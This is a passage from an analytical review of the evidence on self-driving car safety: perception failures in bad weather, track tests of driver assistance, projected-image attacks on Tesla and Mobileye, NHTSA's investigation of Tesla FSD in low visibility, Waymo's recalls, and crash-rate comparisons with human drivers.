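While the car was moving, the system sometimes lost track of a detected vehicle for a few frames. The researchers suspect that these gaps kept the planner from settling on a stable path. On drives that didn't fail, the system still detected at least 94 per cent of the vehicles within five metres. Engineers who divide a safety argument between detection and planning would have to count a short gap as a detection error, because an average over separate frames can hide it.

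For the modular system, Lambertenghi and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.40 between the loss of detections on the recording and failure on the road, lower than for the camera network. This gives little support to their suggestion that the modular design makes failures more predictable by separating perception from control. The two systems also used different sensors, so the study can't separate the effect of the design from the effect of using lidar.

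### Fine-tuning for real rain, glare and mud

The researchers then trained the end-to-end network further on the original training images and one altered copy of each, with a disturbance of random type and severity. They drove the full street three times with each version of the network in normal conditions, on a wet road, with mud on the windscreen, in sun glare and with real raindrops.

The original network finished all three drives in normal conditions, one of three on the wet road and none of the nine in mud, glare or raindrops. All three of its drives in glare ended in a collision, two of them within the first 14 per cent of the route. The fine-tuned network finished all 15 drives and stayed closer to the reference path.

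Real raindrops stopped the original network every time, although synthetic ones at the highest severity had not. The comparison isn't exact because the synthetic test used a shorter part of the street. An engineer with only the synthetic result would still have expected this car to cope with drops on the glass.

Twelve successes out of twelve in bad conditions, compared with one out of twelve, is a large improvement, but it doesn't establish a low failure rate. Even if the twelve drives were independent, the true failure rate could be up to 22 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

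It is also unclear how far the benefit extends. The altered images included raindrops, glare and splatter, so three of the four bad conditions resembled something from training. Fu and colleagues found that training on altered images gave little protection against changes of a different kind. The wet road is the best evidence here of a wider benefit, because none of the alterations imitated one. The study did not include a network given the same amount of extra training on unaltered images. The fine-tuned network also did slightly better in normal conditions, so some of the gain may come from more training, although that seems unlikely to explain most of it.

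These results come from one car on one street that the network had already learned. The researchers trained it in autumn and tested it in winter, when different cars were parked there, but the street had no junctions or pedestrian crossings. Since the network only steers, the study can't show whether an end-to-end model would brake for a person in the rain. A current driving model with a large pretrained encoder might respond quite differently to the same 41 disturbances. The method would be easier to apply to other models than the results, because the researchers altered the sensor data before it reached the driving system, without changing the system itself.

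### Track tests of driver assistance in rain

Motoring and insurance organisations have tested production cars running the manufacturers' own software, which few academic studies do. However, these tests mostly cover driver assistance functions, such as lane keeping and automatic emergency braking, which do much less than a full driving model.

*Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021) reports tests by AAA, the American motoring association, on four 2020 models. A tank and pump in each car's cargo area fed a nozzle that sprayed one litre of water a minute over the windscreen while the wipers ran at medium speed. The road stayed dry and the testers didn't spray the radar, so the results reflect only how the water affected the camera's view, not the longer braking distance on a wet road.

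With the spray on, the cars crossed a lane marking in 11 of 16 lane-keeping runs at 72 km/h. The Volkswagen Tiguan left its lane in all four of its runs and the Toyota RAV4 in two. The RAV4 had also left the road in one of its four dry runs, so water wasn't the only cause.

In the emergency braking test, the cars approached a stationary dummy car. AAA left out the Tiguan, whose emergency braking uses only radar. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision.

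| Car | 40 km/h, dry | 40 km/h, spray | 56 km/h, dry | 56 km/h, spray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buick Enclave | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Hyundai Santa Fe | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Toyota RAV4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

For the faster runs, AAA reports a rise in collisions from 17 to 33 per cent. The whole rise comes from the RAV4, which hit the dummy at 36 km/h in its worst run. The Santa Fe never hit it, and the Buick did slightly better with the spray than without. The average over the three cars therefore describes none of them well, and a safety case for a particular vehicle needs tests of that vehicle. At the lower speed, AAA's figure of 17 per cent seems to include two runs that the testers cancelled to protect the RAV4 from damage. Without those runs, it would be 20 per cent.

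AAA also stamped a pattern of dirt and insect remains onto the glass in front of the cameras. No car hit the dummy in those runs, and AAA found no harm to lane keeping. The mud in the Passat study stopped the original network every time, but the two results don't conflict because the amount of dirt and the systems behind the camera were so different.

### Reflective clothing at night

Some objects that help human drivers can make a car perform worse. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested the effects of street lighting and pedestrian clothing on braking for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation that rates cars. A dummy crossed the track at right angles in front of each of three cars travelling at 40 km/h, with either no street lighting or one of two lighting levels.

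Zino reports in *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* that the Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84 per cent of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88 per cent, while the Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one. The Honda and the Mazda didn't slow down when the dummy wore reflective strips. People wear these strips so that drivers will notice them sooner, and road workers and police officers often wear them in places where a car already has to deal with an unusual scene.

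The Forester's result shows that production systems can handle reflective clothing. Darkness on its own is a wider problem. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* reports that the benefit of pedestrian braking systems in real traffic disappears at night. A good daytime result with an ordinary dummy wouldn't test the effects of reflective clothing or darkness, which both matter to an operator that wants to drive at night.

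### Flashing emergency lights

In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) studied another accidental distractor, flashing lights, to see whether it could help explain why Teslas on Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles. The team, mainly from Ben-Gurion University with a co-author at Fujitsu, filmed a car with emergency lights on its roof, first with the lights off and then with them on. They used the cameras of seven commercial systems, including a 2023 Tesla Model 3, and ran the footage through four open-source object detectors.

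A detector gives each object a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a driving system typically ignores anything below a chosen threshold. In the Tesla footage, the scores for the car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off. With the lights on, they fluctuated, and for three of the detectors they sometimes fell below 0.4. In one frame, a detector that had scored the car at 0.98 gave it 0.03.

Two further measurements suggest that the lights caused this. In footage from another camera, the scores rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, and a light sensor pointed at the lamps recorded the same rhythm. The scores also varied much more in darkness than in daylight.

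The researchers filmed 14 flash patterns for 30 seconds each. A blue light had little effect on one detector, but with a red and blue light, a fifth of its scores were below 0.4. Tracking software links detections from frame to frame and might have filled in missed detections, but it didn't help.

This is good evidence about the detectors, but Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's software, and they state that the real causes of the crashes may be different. An end-to-end model might have no detection threshold for a score to fall below. Flicker could still disturb its path, but showing that would require testing the path itself.

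The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, replied to the researchers that it knew of driver assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately" to flashing emergency lights under certain circumstances. Tesla thanked the researchers but said that "adversarial modifications to the environment" were outside its reward programme for reported security flaws. That answer makes sense for lights that someone sets up to confuse cars, but not for a fire engine at the scene of an accident, which a car has to expect on any road.

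### Projected people and signs on billboards

The best-known tests with deliberate distractors also come from Ben-Gurion University, and three of the researchers behind them later worked on the study of emergency lights. *MobilBye* (2019) showed that a projected traffic sign could deceive a Mobileye driver assistance unit. *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) extended this to a car that drives itself under supervision, a Tesla Model X with two generations of Tesla's driving computer (HW 2.5 and HW 3). The researchers use the term "phantom" for a flat image that a car treats as a real object.

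In one test, researchers projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a closed road. The Tesla, with the older computer, displayed a person ahead and braked from 29 to 23 km/h. In another, reported in *Demo* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2021), a television screen on a campus road stood in for a digital billboard. A stop sign appeared in an advertisement for half a second, and the car, this time with the newer computer, stopped in the middle of the road. The project page by Nassi and colleagues gives the duration as an eighth of a second, not the published half-second. The Mobileye 630, which warns the driver but doesn't brake, issued false alerts for similar images.

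Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* describes a third test, in which projected lane markings led the Tesla towards the oncoming lane. This is the most worrying of the tests, because a needless stop is dangerous mainly if another car is close behind.

The researchers describe the pedestrian and billboard tests as single demonstrations. One success in one try is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with any true success rate above 5 per cent, so it shows that the car could react this way but gives almost no information about how reliably it would.

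The manufacturers' replies, which the researchers passed on to Threatpost, suggest a disagreement about what counts as a fault. Mobileye answered that its system "saw an image of a street sign, and this is good enough". That is defensible for a unit that only reads signs to the driver, but it would be a poor answer for a car that stops by itself. Tesla declined to comment because the researchers had switched on an experimental function for recognising stop signs. The researchers replied that this function had played no part in the car's braking for the projected person or its move towards the oncoming lane.

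The Tesla in these tests also had radar, which would have detected nothing where the pedestrian seemed to be. Nassi and colleagues believe the car followed a "better safe than sorry" rule and braked for anything that even one sensor detected. If so, the rule caused needless braking but was sensible, because a car that waits for two sensors to agree may hit a real pedestrian whom one of them misses.

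The team tried to avoid this dilemma with a filter that uses only the camera. Four small networks check whether an object's light, context, surface and depth look real. In the team's tests, the combined networks had a true-positive rate of 99.4 per cent and no false positives. Those tests were on images, so a manufacturer would still need to show that the filter doesn't delay or suppress braking for real people on the road.

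Both HW 2.5 and HW 3 reacted to phantoms, and this is the only case in the series where a newer version of a system was retested. Tesla has since replaced the software with end-to-end driving models, so the results don't show whether its current cars would react too. In Fail2Drive's simulated drives, the strongest models mostly ignored irrelevant objects but failed at a wall with a photograph of a road on it. A new test on a closed road, with many runs and an unaltered advertisement for comparison, would provide stronger evidence than either the earlier tests or the simulations.

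### Accidental and deliberate distractors

Feldman and colleagues distinguish between a car meeting a police vehicle with its lights on and someone setting up the same lights to make cars fail. The two cases can look identical to a camera, but an operator has to estimate their frequencies in different ways.

Accidental distractors occur at a rate that engineers can measure. If a car meets distractors of kind $k$ on average $\lambda_k$ times per kilometre and reacts dangerously with probability $p_k$, the expected number of dangerous reactions per kilometre is

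$$R = \sum_k \lambda_k\, p_k.$$

Ordinary fleet recordings provide $\lambda_k$, even if a human was driving, and repeated track tests provide $p_k$. Suppose the cars in a fleet meet a parked emergency vehicle with flashing lights at night once every 10,000 km and react dangerously in one of 1,000 such meetings. That gives one dangerous reaction per 10 million km. A fleet of 100 cars that each drive 200 km a night would have one about every 500 nights. The operator can then decide whether to accept that rate or have the cars avoid such scenes.

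None of this works for an attack. The researchers told Threatpost that nobody had yet found a phantom attack outside their experiments, but a record without attacks depends more on how interested potential attackers are than on how well the car resists them. The rate could jump within days if someone published an easy method. Fleet recordings don't help much either. *bAdvertisement* (2022) considers road signs hidden in printed advertisements so that neither the printer nor passing drivers notice them. Such pictures would almost never arise by accident, so an engineer would probably find none in past recordings.

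The probability of a dangerous reaction also changes its meaning. For accidental distractors, engineers can average over the angles, distances and light levels that cars really meet. An attacker can choose the worst combination and wait. If an image on a billboard stopped only one passing car in 20, and each car reacted independently, the chance that at least one of 60 cars would stop is

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95.$$

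A single successful demonstration is therefore much stronger evidence against a claim that the car resists attack than against a claim that accidental failures are rare. Many cars in a fleet also run the same software, so an image that works on one will probably work on the others.

Operators can't tell accidental distractors from deliberate ones by appearance alone. An advertiser may print a stop sign on a poster with no thought of self-driving cars, and a prankster may put up the same poster to fool them. The operator would have to include the advertiser's poster in its estimate of everyday risk. For the prankster's, it would need to limit the harm that any such image can do, for instance by checking an unexpected stop sign against a map, while making sure the car still obeys a temporary sign that road workers put up that morning.

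## Investigations and recalls of vehicles on the road

Crash investigations start from failures in ordinary traffic, so they can reveal problems that nobody thought to set up in a track test. The most relevant one for bad weather is NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. Those cars ran FSD as a level 2 system, so a person had to supervise throughout. Waymo's 2026 recalls, by comparison, involved cars with nobody at the wheel.

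### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October 2024. Its opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in which a Tesla had entered an area of poor visibility with FSD engaged. One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved a reported injury.

Three weeks later, in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA defined reduced visibility as conditions the car cannot clear by itself. It noted that wipers and headlights may deal with general rain and darkness. The investigation is therefore poor evidence about ordinary wet-weather driving.

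On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it seeks a recall or closes an investigation. By then it had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury. The investigation covered about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA's closing summary of the first stage, reports that in the crashes reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

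Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar surroundings. In each, the warning was late or absent, and FSD had either lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA does not say how many there were, and some may be among the nine.

NHTSA has asked Tesla for video of the crashes, which could help the agency's engineers work out whether glare or dust had completely hidden a vehicle that FSD lost track of, or whether the vehicle was still visible and FSD missed it. But the saved video may contain less detail than the network received, so a vehicle that can't be seen in the video may still have been detectable.

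NHTSA also narrowed its description of the problem. In 2024 it was investigating whether FSD reacted appropriately to poor visibility. By 2026, the alleged defect was that FSD's degradation detection failed to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver. A camera system that cannot see through fog could still meet that standard if it recognised the fog early enough to warn the driver.

There may have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

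### How early a warning has to come

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, towards a stationary vehicle hidden in fog. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs

$$27.8 \times 1.5 + \frac{27.8^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 97 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. The warning must therefore come at least 3.5 seconds before the car would reach the vehicle. For a driver who has looked away and takes 3 seconds to react, it must come 5 seconds before. With one second's warning, neither driver would have started to brake.

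In its July 2026 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks for the delays between fog or glare coming into view and the system recognising it, between first detection and the alert, and between the alert and FSD switching off. NHTSA has not published these delays.

The letter also covers how noticeable the alert was. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver who isn't looking at the screen could easily miss a silent message. Tesla may have wanted to reduce nuisance alarms, which people learn to ignore, but its reasons are not public.

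Tesla calls two versions of the detection software Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. NHTSA asks how many images of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train each one, where it set the threshold for a warning, and how many correct and false detections resulted. Lowering the threshold would produce earlier warnings, but also more warnings in harmless haze. NHTSA therefore asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless slowdowns in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused more missed detections.

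The two kinds of error can lead to different regulatory outcomes. On the day it sent this letter, NHTSA closed a separate investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). The visibility case could also end without a recall, although it has reached a later stage than the braking case did.

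### Tesla's updates and its argument for cameras

Tesla introduced its degradation detection in mid-2021, when it began to switch from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. That crash had happened seven months earlier, on 28 November 2023. Judging by the dates, the crash may have prompted the update, but NHTSA doesn't claim that it did.

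According to Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. An earlier warning could count as an effect even if the driver still crashed. Tesla identified no likely effect on the other six crashes, so the update looks like a partial remedy at best.

In the document that opened the engineering analysis, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA expressed doubts about the detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated". But it acknowledged that it didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it, so the evidence against the newer version is weaker. NHTSA plans to analyse six more recent incidents, which may help.

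In April 2025, Tesla said that a feature it calls direct photon counting eliminated the degradation caused by glare. The name suggests that the network receives the camera sensor's raw readings, before other software turns them into a picture. That could preserve contrast that the processing would have removed, but it could not restore detail that the sensor never recorded. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its test results and a list of the cars that have the feature.

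Tesla did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment on the upgrade, according to TTNews' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026). Tesla states on its website that drivers must actively supervise FSD and that the system does not make the car autonomous. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has defended the choice of cameras in public posts and in messages to the news site Electrek. In the messages, quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Musk argued that ordinary radar adds more noise than useful information. He accepted that high-resolution radar combined with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed, which Electrek disputes.

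Musk could be right about radar's effect on average driving but wrong about its effect in fog. Most driving happens in clear weather, so a radar that causes a few needless slowdowns there might make the average worse even if it prevents crashes in the rare conditions that NHTSA is investigating. A useful comparison would test the car with and without radar in those conditions. NHTSA has asked for much of the necessary data, including how far away each version since 2020 could detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

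Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes another of Musk's arguments, that people also drive with eyes and biological neural networks. But people misjudge distances in fog, so human vision is a low standard for driving in it.

NHTSA has also requested everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it believes is relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. Electrek infers that the document almost certainly contains an analysis showing that radar detects things cameras miss. That is possible, but the title would also suit an engineer's proposal with no test results.

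The letter also asks Tesla to assess 15 public statements, including "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". NHTSA had suggested in 2024 that drivers might not know they were responsible for choosing the conditions in which to use FSD. A safety case that relies on drivers to keep the car within its operational design domain needs evidence that they know the limits, and statements like these make that harder to show.

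Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. By early December, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation, and no reply from Tesla had become public. An AI-written article by 试驾备忘录 (2026), *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, still treated the case as open on 5 December.

### Which software was driving

The investigation covers all versions of FSD, both Beta and Supervised, so it may include crashes involving both the older modular software and end-to-end models. Tesla began releasing version 12, its first end-to-end version, to customers in early 2024. The fatal crash happened earlier, so it almost certainly involved the older software. The six later incidents are more likely to have involved an end-to-end model.

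In 2024 and again in 2026, NHTSA asked for the software version in each crash, but it has not published the answers. In *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Lambert (2026) found that Tesla redacts the software version, the description of the crash and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area in virtually all of its public crash reports. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their crash descriptions.

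The case therefore can't show whether end-to-end models handle fog better or worse than modular systems. It is stronger evidence about camera-only sensing and degradation detection, which matter for both designs. If glare hides a vehicle from the cameras, neither design can react to it, and a driver warned late has too little time to respond with either one.

The crashes also required both the system and the supervising driver to fail. Tesla could argue that an attentive driver would have avoided some of them, but the developer of a driverless car couldn't make that argument. To reuse FSD's degradation detection, that developer would need to explain why these late warnings wouldn't happen in a driverless car, or show that the car could respond in time.

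### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's cars use lidar and radar as well as cameras. In 2026, the company filed at least four recalls, changing the software or the conditions in which it allowed the cars to drive. Only one of the four clearly involved weather.

| Recall | What the cars did | Role of weather | Role of perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads, May | Slowed for floodwater but drove on | Direct cause of the hazard | The car detected the water |
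| Freeway construction zones, June | Drove into closed areas | None reported | Failed recognition in Phoenix, and possibly in the Bay Area |
| Closed freeway lanes, November | Drove into closed lanes | None reported | Failed recognition was part of the problem |
| Manual traffic control, November | Failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | None reported | Not established |

The flood case began on 20 April, when an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and continued. Better sensors would not have solved this problem, because the car had detected the water and the error was in how it responded. That day, Waymo began keeping its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This narrowed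 the operational design domain while engineers worked on a permanent remedy.

The construction-zone recall followed two groups of incidents. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six events in Phoenix in April in which its cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. In the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributes those events to its cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone.

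That "and/or" matters because a car that misses the closure needs better recognition, while one that recognises it and enters anyway needs different priorities. Waymo's system produces readable intermediate results, so its engineers may know which failure occurred in each car, but an outside assessor can't tell from the filing.

Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software to address both problems, and began to resume freeway trips on 25 June. But *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), citing Waymo's next recall filing, reports that the cars entered closed lanes at least eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo released an update on 6 November so that the cars would encounter closed lanes less often. A few days later, three more cars entered freeway lanes that cones marked as closed.

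California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to the department's account, summarised in The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, three cars had entered construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries related to the closed lanes. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the company also paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

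Waymo filed the two November recalls on the 19th. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they cover 4,488 vehicles. A Waymo spokesperson described them as standard steps in refining the technology. Recalls show that a company is acting on problems it finds, but the autumn incidents show that the June remedy didn't work for every kind of closure. Nobody outside Waymo can tell whether such errors became rarer, because the company hasn't published how many closures its cars handled correctly.

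Radar might have detected some of the vehicles that FSD lost in glare or dust. But Waymo's cars had both radar and lidar, and they still drove between cones into closed lanes. Besides measuring the position of each cone, a car must recognise that a row of them closes the road. In Fail2Drive's simulated drives, a planner given exact object positions also failed at unfamiliar roadworks.

### Why a case report doesn't give a failure rate

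One late warning is enough to disprove a claim that FSD always warns the driver in time. It doesn't show how often late warnings happen. To estimate the rate of crashes in poor visibility, an investigator would need

$$\lambda = \frac{n}{q\,m},$$

where $n$ is the number of known crashes, $q$ is the share of all such crashes that the investigator has found, and $m$ is the distance that FSD drove in those conditions.

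Neither $q$ nor $m$ is public for the nine crashes, so they are compatible with very different crash rates. If the investigator had found every crash and FSD had driven 10 million km in such conditions, the rate would be one crash per 1.1 million km. If the investigator had found only half of them and FSD had driven 500 million km, it would be one per 28 million km. Dividing the nine crashes by 3.2 million vehicles doesn't give the rate either, because that figure includes every car that has ever had FSD activated, however little its owner used it in fog.

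NHTSA's findings also depend on which failures lead to crashes. If FSD warns early enough and the driver takes over, there is usually no crash to investigate, so NHTSA would find mostly late or missing warnings even if the system normally worked well. For the same reason, crash reports leave out many failures. If supervisors prevented a crash in 99 of every 100 dangerous failures, nine crashes would mean about 900 failures. A company planning to remove the supervisor would need to know the total number of failures.

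Crash reporting rules also leave gaps. A standing order that NHTSA issued in 2021 requires carmakers to report a crash if a driver assistance system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before impact and either someone was hurt or killed or a vehicle needed towing. As Lambert describes them, these rules can cover a crash that happened after the driver had taken over but leave out a minor collision in fog.

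Tesla accounts for nearly 4,000 of the reported crashes, roughly 85 per cent of the industry's total. Lambert, who is generally critical of the company, accepts that this may reflect how much its customers use the systems. Lambert has identified some of the fatal crashes by matching the dates, places and vehicles in the reports with local news. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three further matches in November. Such matches can show that a system was engaged around the time of a crash, but not that it caused the crash.

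Comparing Tesla's nine crashes with Waymo's eleven lane incidents in autumn would be equally misleading. Tesla's cases are collisions that a supervisor failed to prevent, whereas some of Waymo's involved cars entering a closed lane without hitting anything. The two companies' cars also drove different distances and met different numbers of hazards.

NHTSA has asked Tesla for its mileage for each month since July 2024, broken down by driving mode and vehicle model. It did not ask for a breakdown by visibility, so even a complete answer would not show how far FSD has driven in glare, fog or dust.

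## What crash rates over millions of miles can show about rare conditions

Researchers can't calculate a crash rate from Tesla's nine crashes in poor visibility, but they can calculate one for Waymo's driverless cars, because Waymo publishes their mileage. Waymo's overall rate compares very well with that of human drivers. It is much weaker evidence of how safe the cars are in fog or heavy rain, because those conditions make up a small part of the mileage and Waymo doesn't report them separately.

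### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's safety data page covers 271.3 million miles (437 million km) that its cars had driven with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
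|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

For injury crashes, these rates mean about 182 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,023.

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate because NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

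The benchmark counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A Waymo that hits someone else's car after driving 100 miles also counts as one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Comparing that rate with the human rate of one crash per 200 miles would make the Waymo look twice as dangerous as the two drivers.

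*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach on the first 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into 11 types. In the latest data, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from human drivers. They had 7 with pedestrians (93 expected) and 2 that involved no other road user (72 expected). The improvement was smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with 169 expected.

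A Poisson calculation from the counts gives a 95 per cent interval of about 79 to 85 per cent for the reduction in injury crashes. For crashes causing serious injury or death, where the rates imply about 3 compared with 58, the interval is about 85 to 99 per cent. These intervals account for chance but not for errors in the benchmark, which could be larger.

### Objections to the comparison

The correction for unreported crashes increases Waymo's estimated advantage but doesn't account for all of it. Without the correction, the human injury rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74 per cent. The airbag comparison uses no such correction and also shows an 82 per cent reduction.

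Waymo produced the data page itself, but an independent study supports its main finding. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22 per cent of them to the police. These included 64 crashes of driverless Waymos in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same areas (95 per cent interval 60 to 75 per cent).

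For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues uses 1.27. Much of the gap probably comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes and its extra weight on dense areas, since the IIHS study covers the whole urban area without that weighting. Waymo's cars still had 76 per cent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark in the IIHS study, compared with 90 per cent fewer on Waymo's page. Dividing Waymo's rate from one source by the human rate from the other would give a meaningless figure.

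Many Waymos are also empty when they crash, so fewer people can be hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 cars were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined how this affects crash severity across all operators of driverless cars. Someone was hurt in 28 per cent of the driverless cars' more serious crashes, compared with 66 per cent of the human drivers'. When empty cars were excluded, the driverless figure rose to 44 per cent, so they accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap.

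A car with no passengers has fewer people to injure, which lowers the injury count regardless of how well the model drives. Waymo replies that its count includes people outside the car and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. The airbag result is the better answer because it shows that empty seats can't explain most of the reduction in injuries.

The human average also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers and people in old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which bodily injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90 per cent lower than for recent human-driven models. Nobody has a comparable rate for sober, attentive drivers, because official mileage data don't record the state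 of the driver. Teoh and colleagues warn that beating the human average doesn't by itself make a car "safe".

### What the crash data show about weather and light

Waymo's page has no breakdown by weather or light. The company argues that comparing drivers in the same places implicitly accounts for many driving conditions. This accounts for climate, since Waymo's cars in a dry city are compared with human drivers in that city, but not for differences in how the two groups spread their driving across hours and days. Waymo acknowledges that it can't adjust for time of day, because the official human mileage is an annual average. Its cities also get little snow, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about driving in snow.

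Teoh and colleagues do report how many crashes happened on wet roads and in the dark.

| Condition | Driverless Waymo crashes | Human drivers' crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Wet road | 2 of 64 (3.1%) | 4.9% |
| Dark | 26 of 64 (40.6%) | 26.7% |

They caution that these shares aren't crash rates, since nobody knows how many of the miles were wet or dark. But the counts can show how much the answer depends on the missing mileage. Let $w_W$ be the share of Waymo's miles on wet roads and $w_H$ the share for human drivers. With 2 Waymo crashes in 50 million miles and 44,602 human ones in 222 billion, the ratio of the two crash rates on wet roads is

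$$\frac{2/(50\,w_W)}{44{,}602/(222{,}000\,w_H)} \approx 0.2\,\frac{w_H}{w_W}.$$

If Waymo and human drivers drove the same share of their miles on wet roads, Waymo's crash rate on those roads would be about 80 per cent lower than the human rate. But with only two crashes, the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate could be anywhere between 0.02 and 0.72. If Waymo's share of wet-road miles were half the human share, the upper limit would be 1.4, or 40 per cent higher than the human rate.

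If robotaxis and other cars did the same share of their driving in the dark, the robotaxis' crash rate would be about 52 per cent below the human rate in darkness, compared with 74 per cent below it in daylight. Robotaxis seem likely to do a larger share of their driving at night, in which case the true reduction in darkness is greater than 52 per cent.

Human crash rates by weather have the same gap, because these figures don't include the miles driven in each condition. In the police records behind the IIHS study, 4.9 per cent of human drivers' crashes happened on wet roads. If 3 per cent of their miles were on wet roads, they crashed about 1.7 times as often per mile there as on dry roads, but if the share was 5 per cent, they crashed about equally often on both. The figures don't list fog and snow separately, so they give no human crash rate in fog to compare with a self-driving car's.

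Other studies give some reason for concern about low light and bad weather. Jang, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) matched 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assisted vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones. They found that the odds of a crash at dawn or dusk were 5.25 times as high for automated vehicles as for human-driven ones. Either low sun or test fleets driving more at those hours could explain this. *SAVeD* (2025), a collection of crash and near-miss videos from social media, shows cars with driver assistance at fault more often in rain, snow and unlit darkness. This evidence is limited because the cars had supervising drivers and people choose which videos to post.

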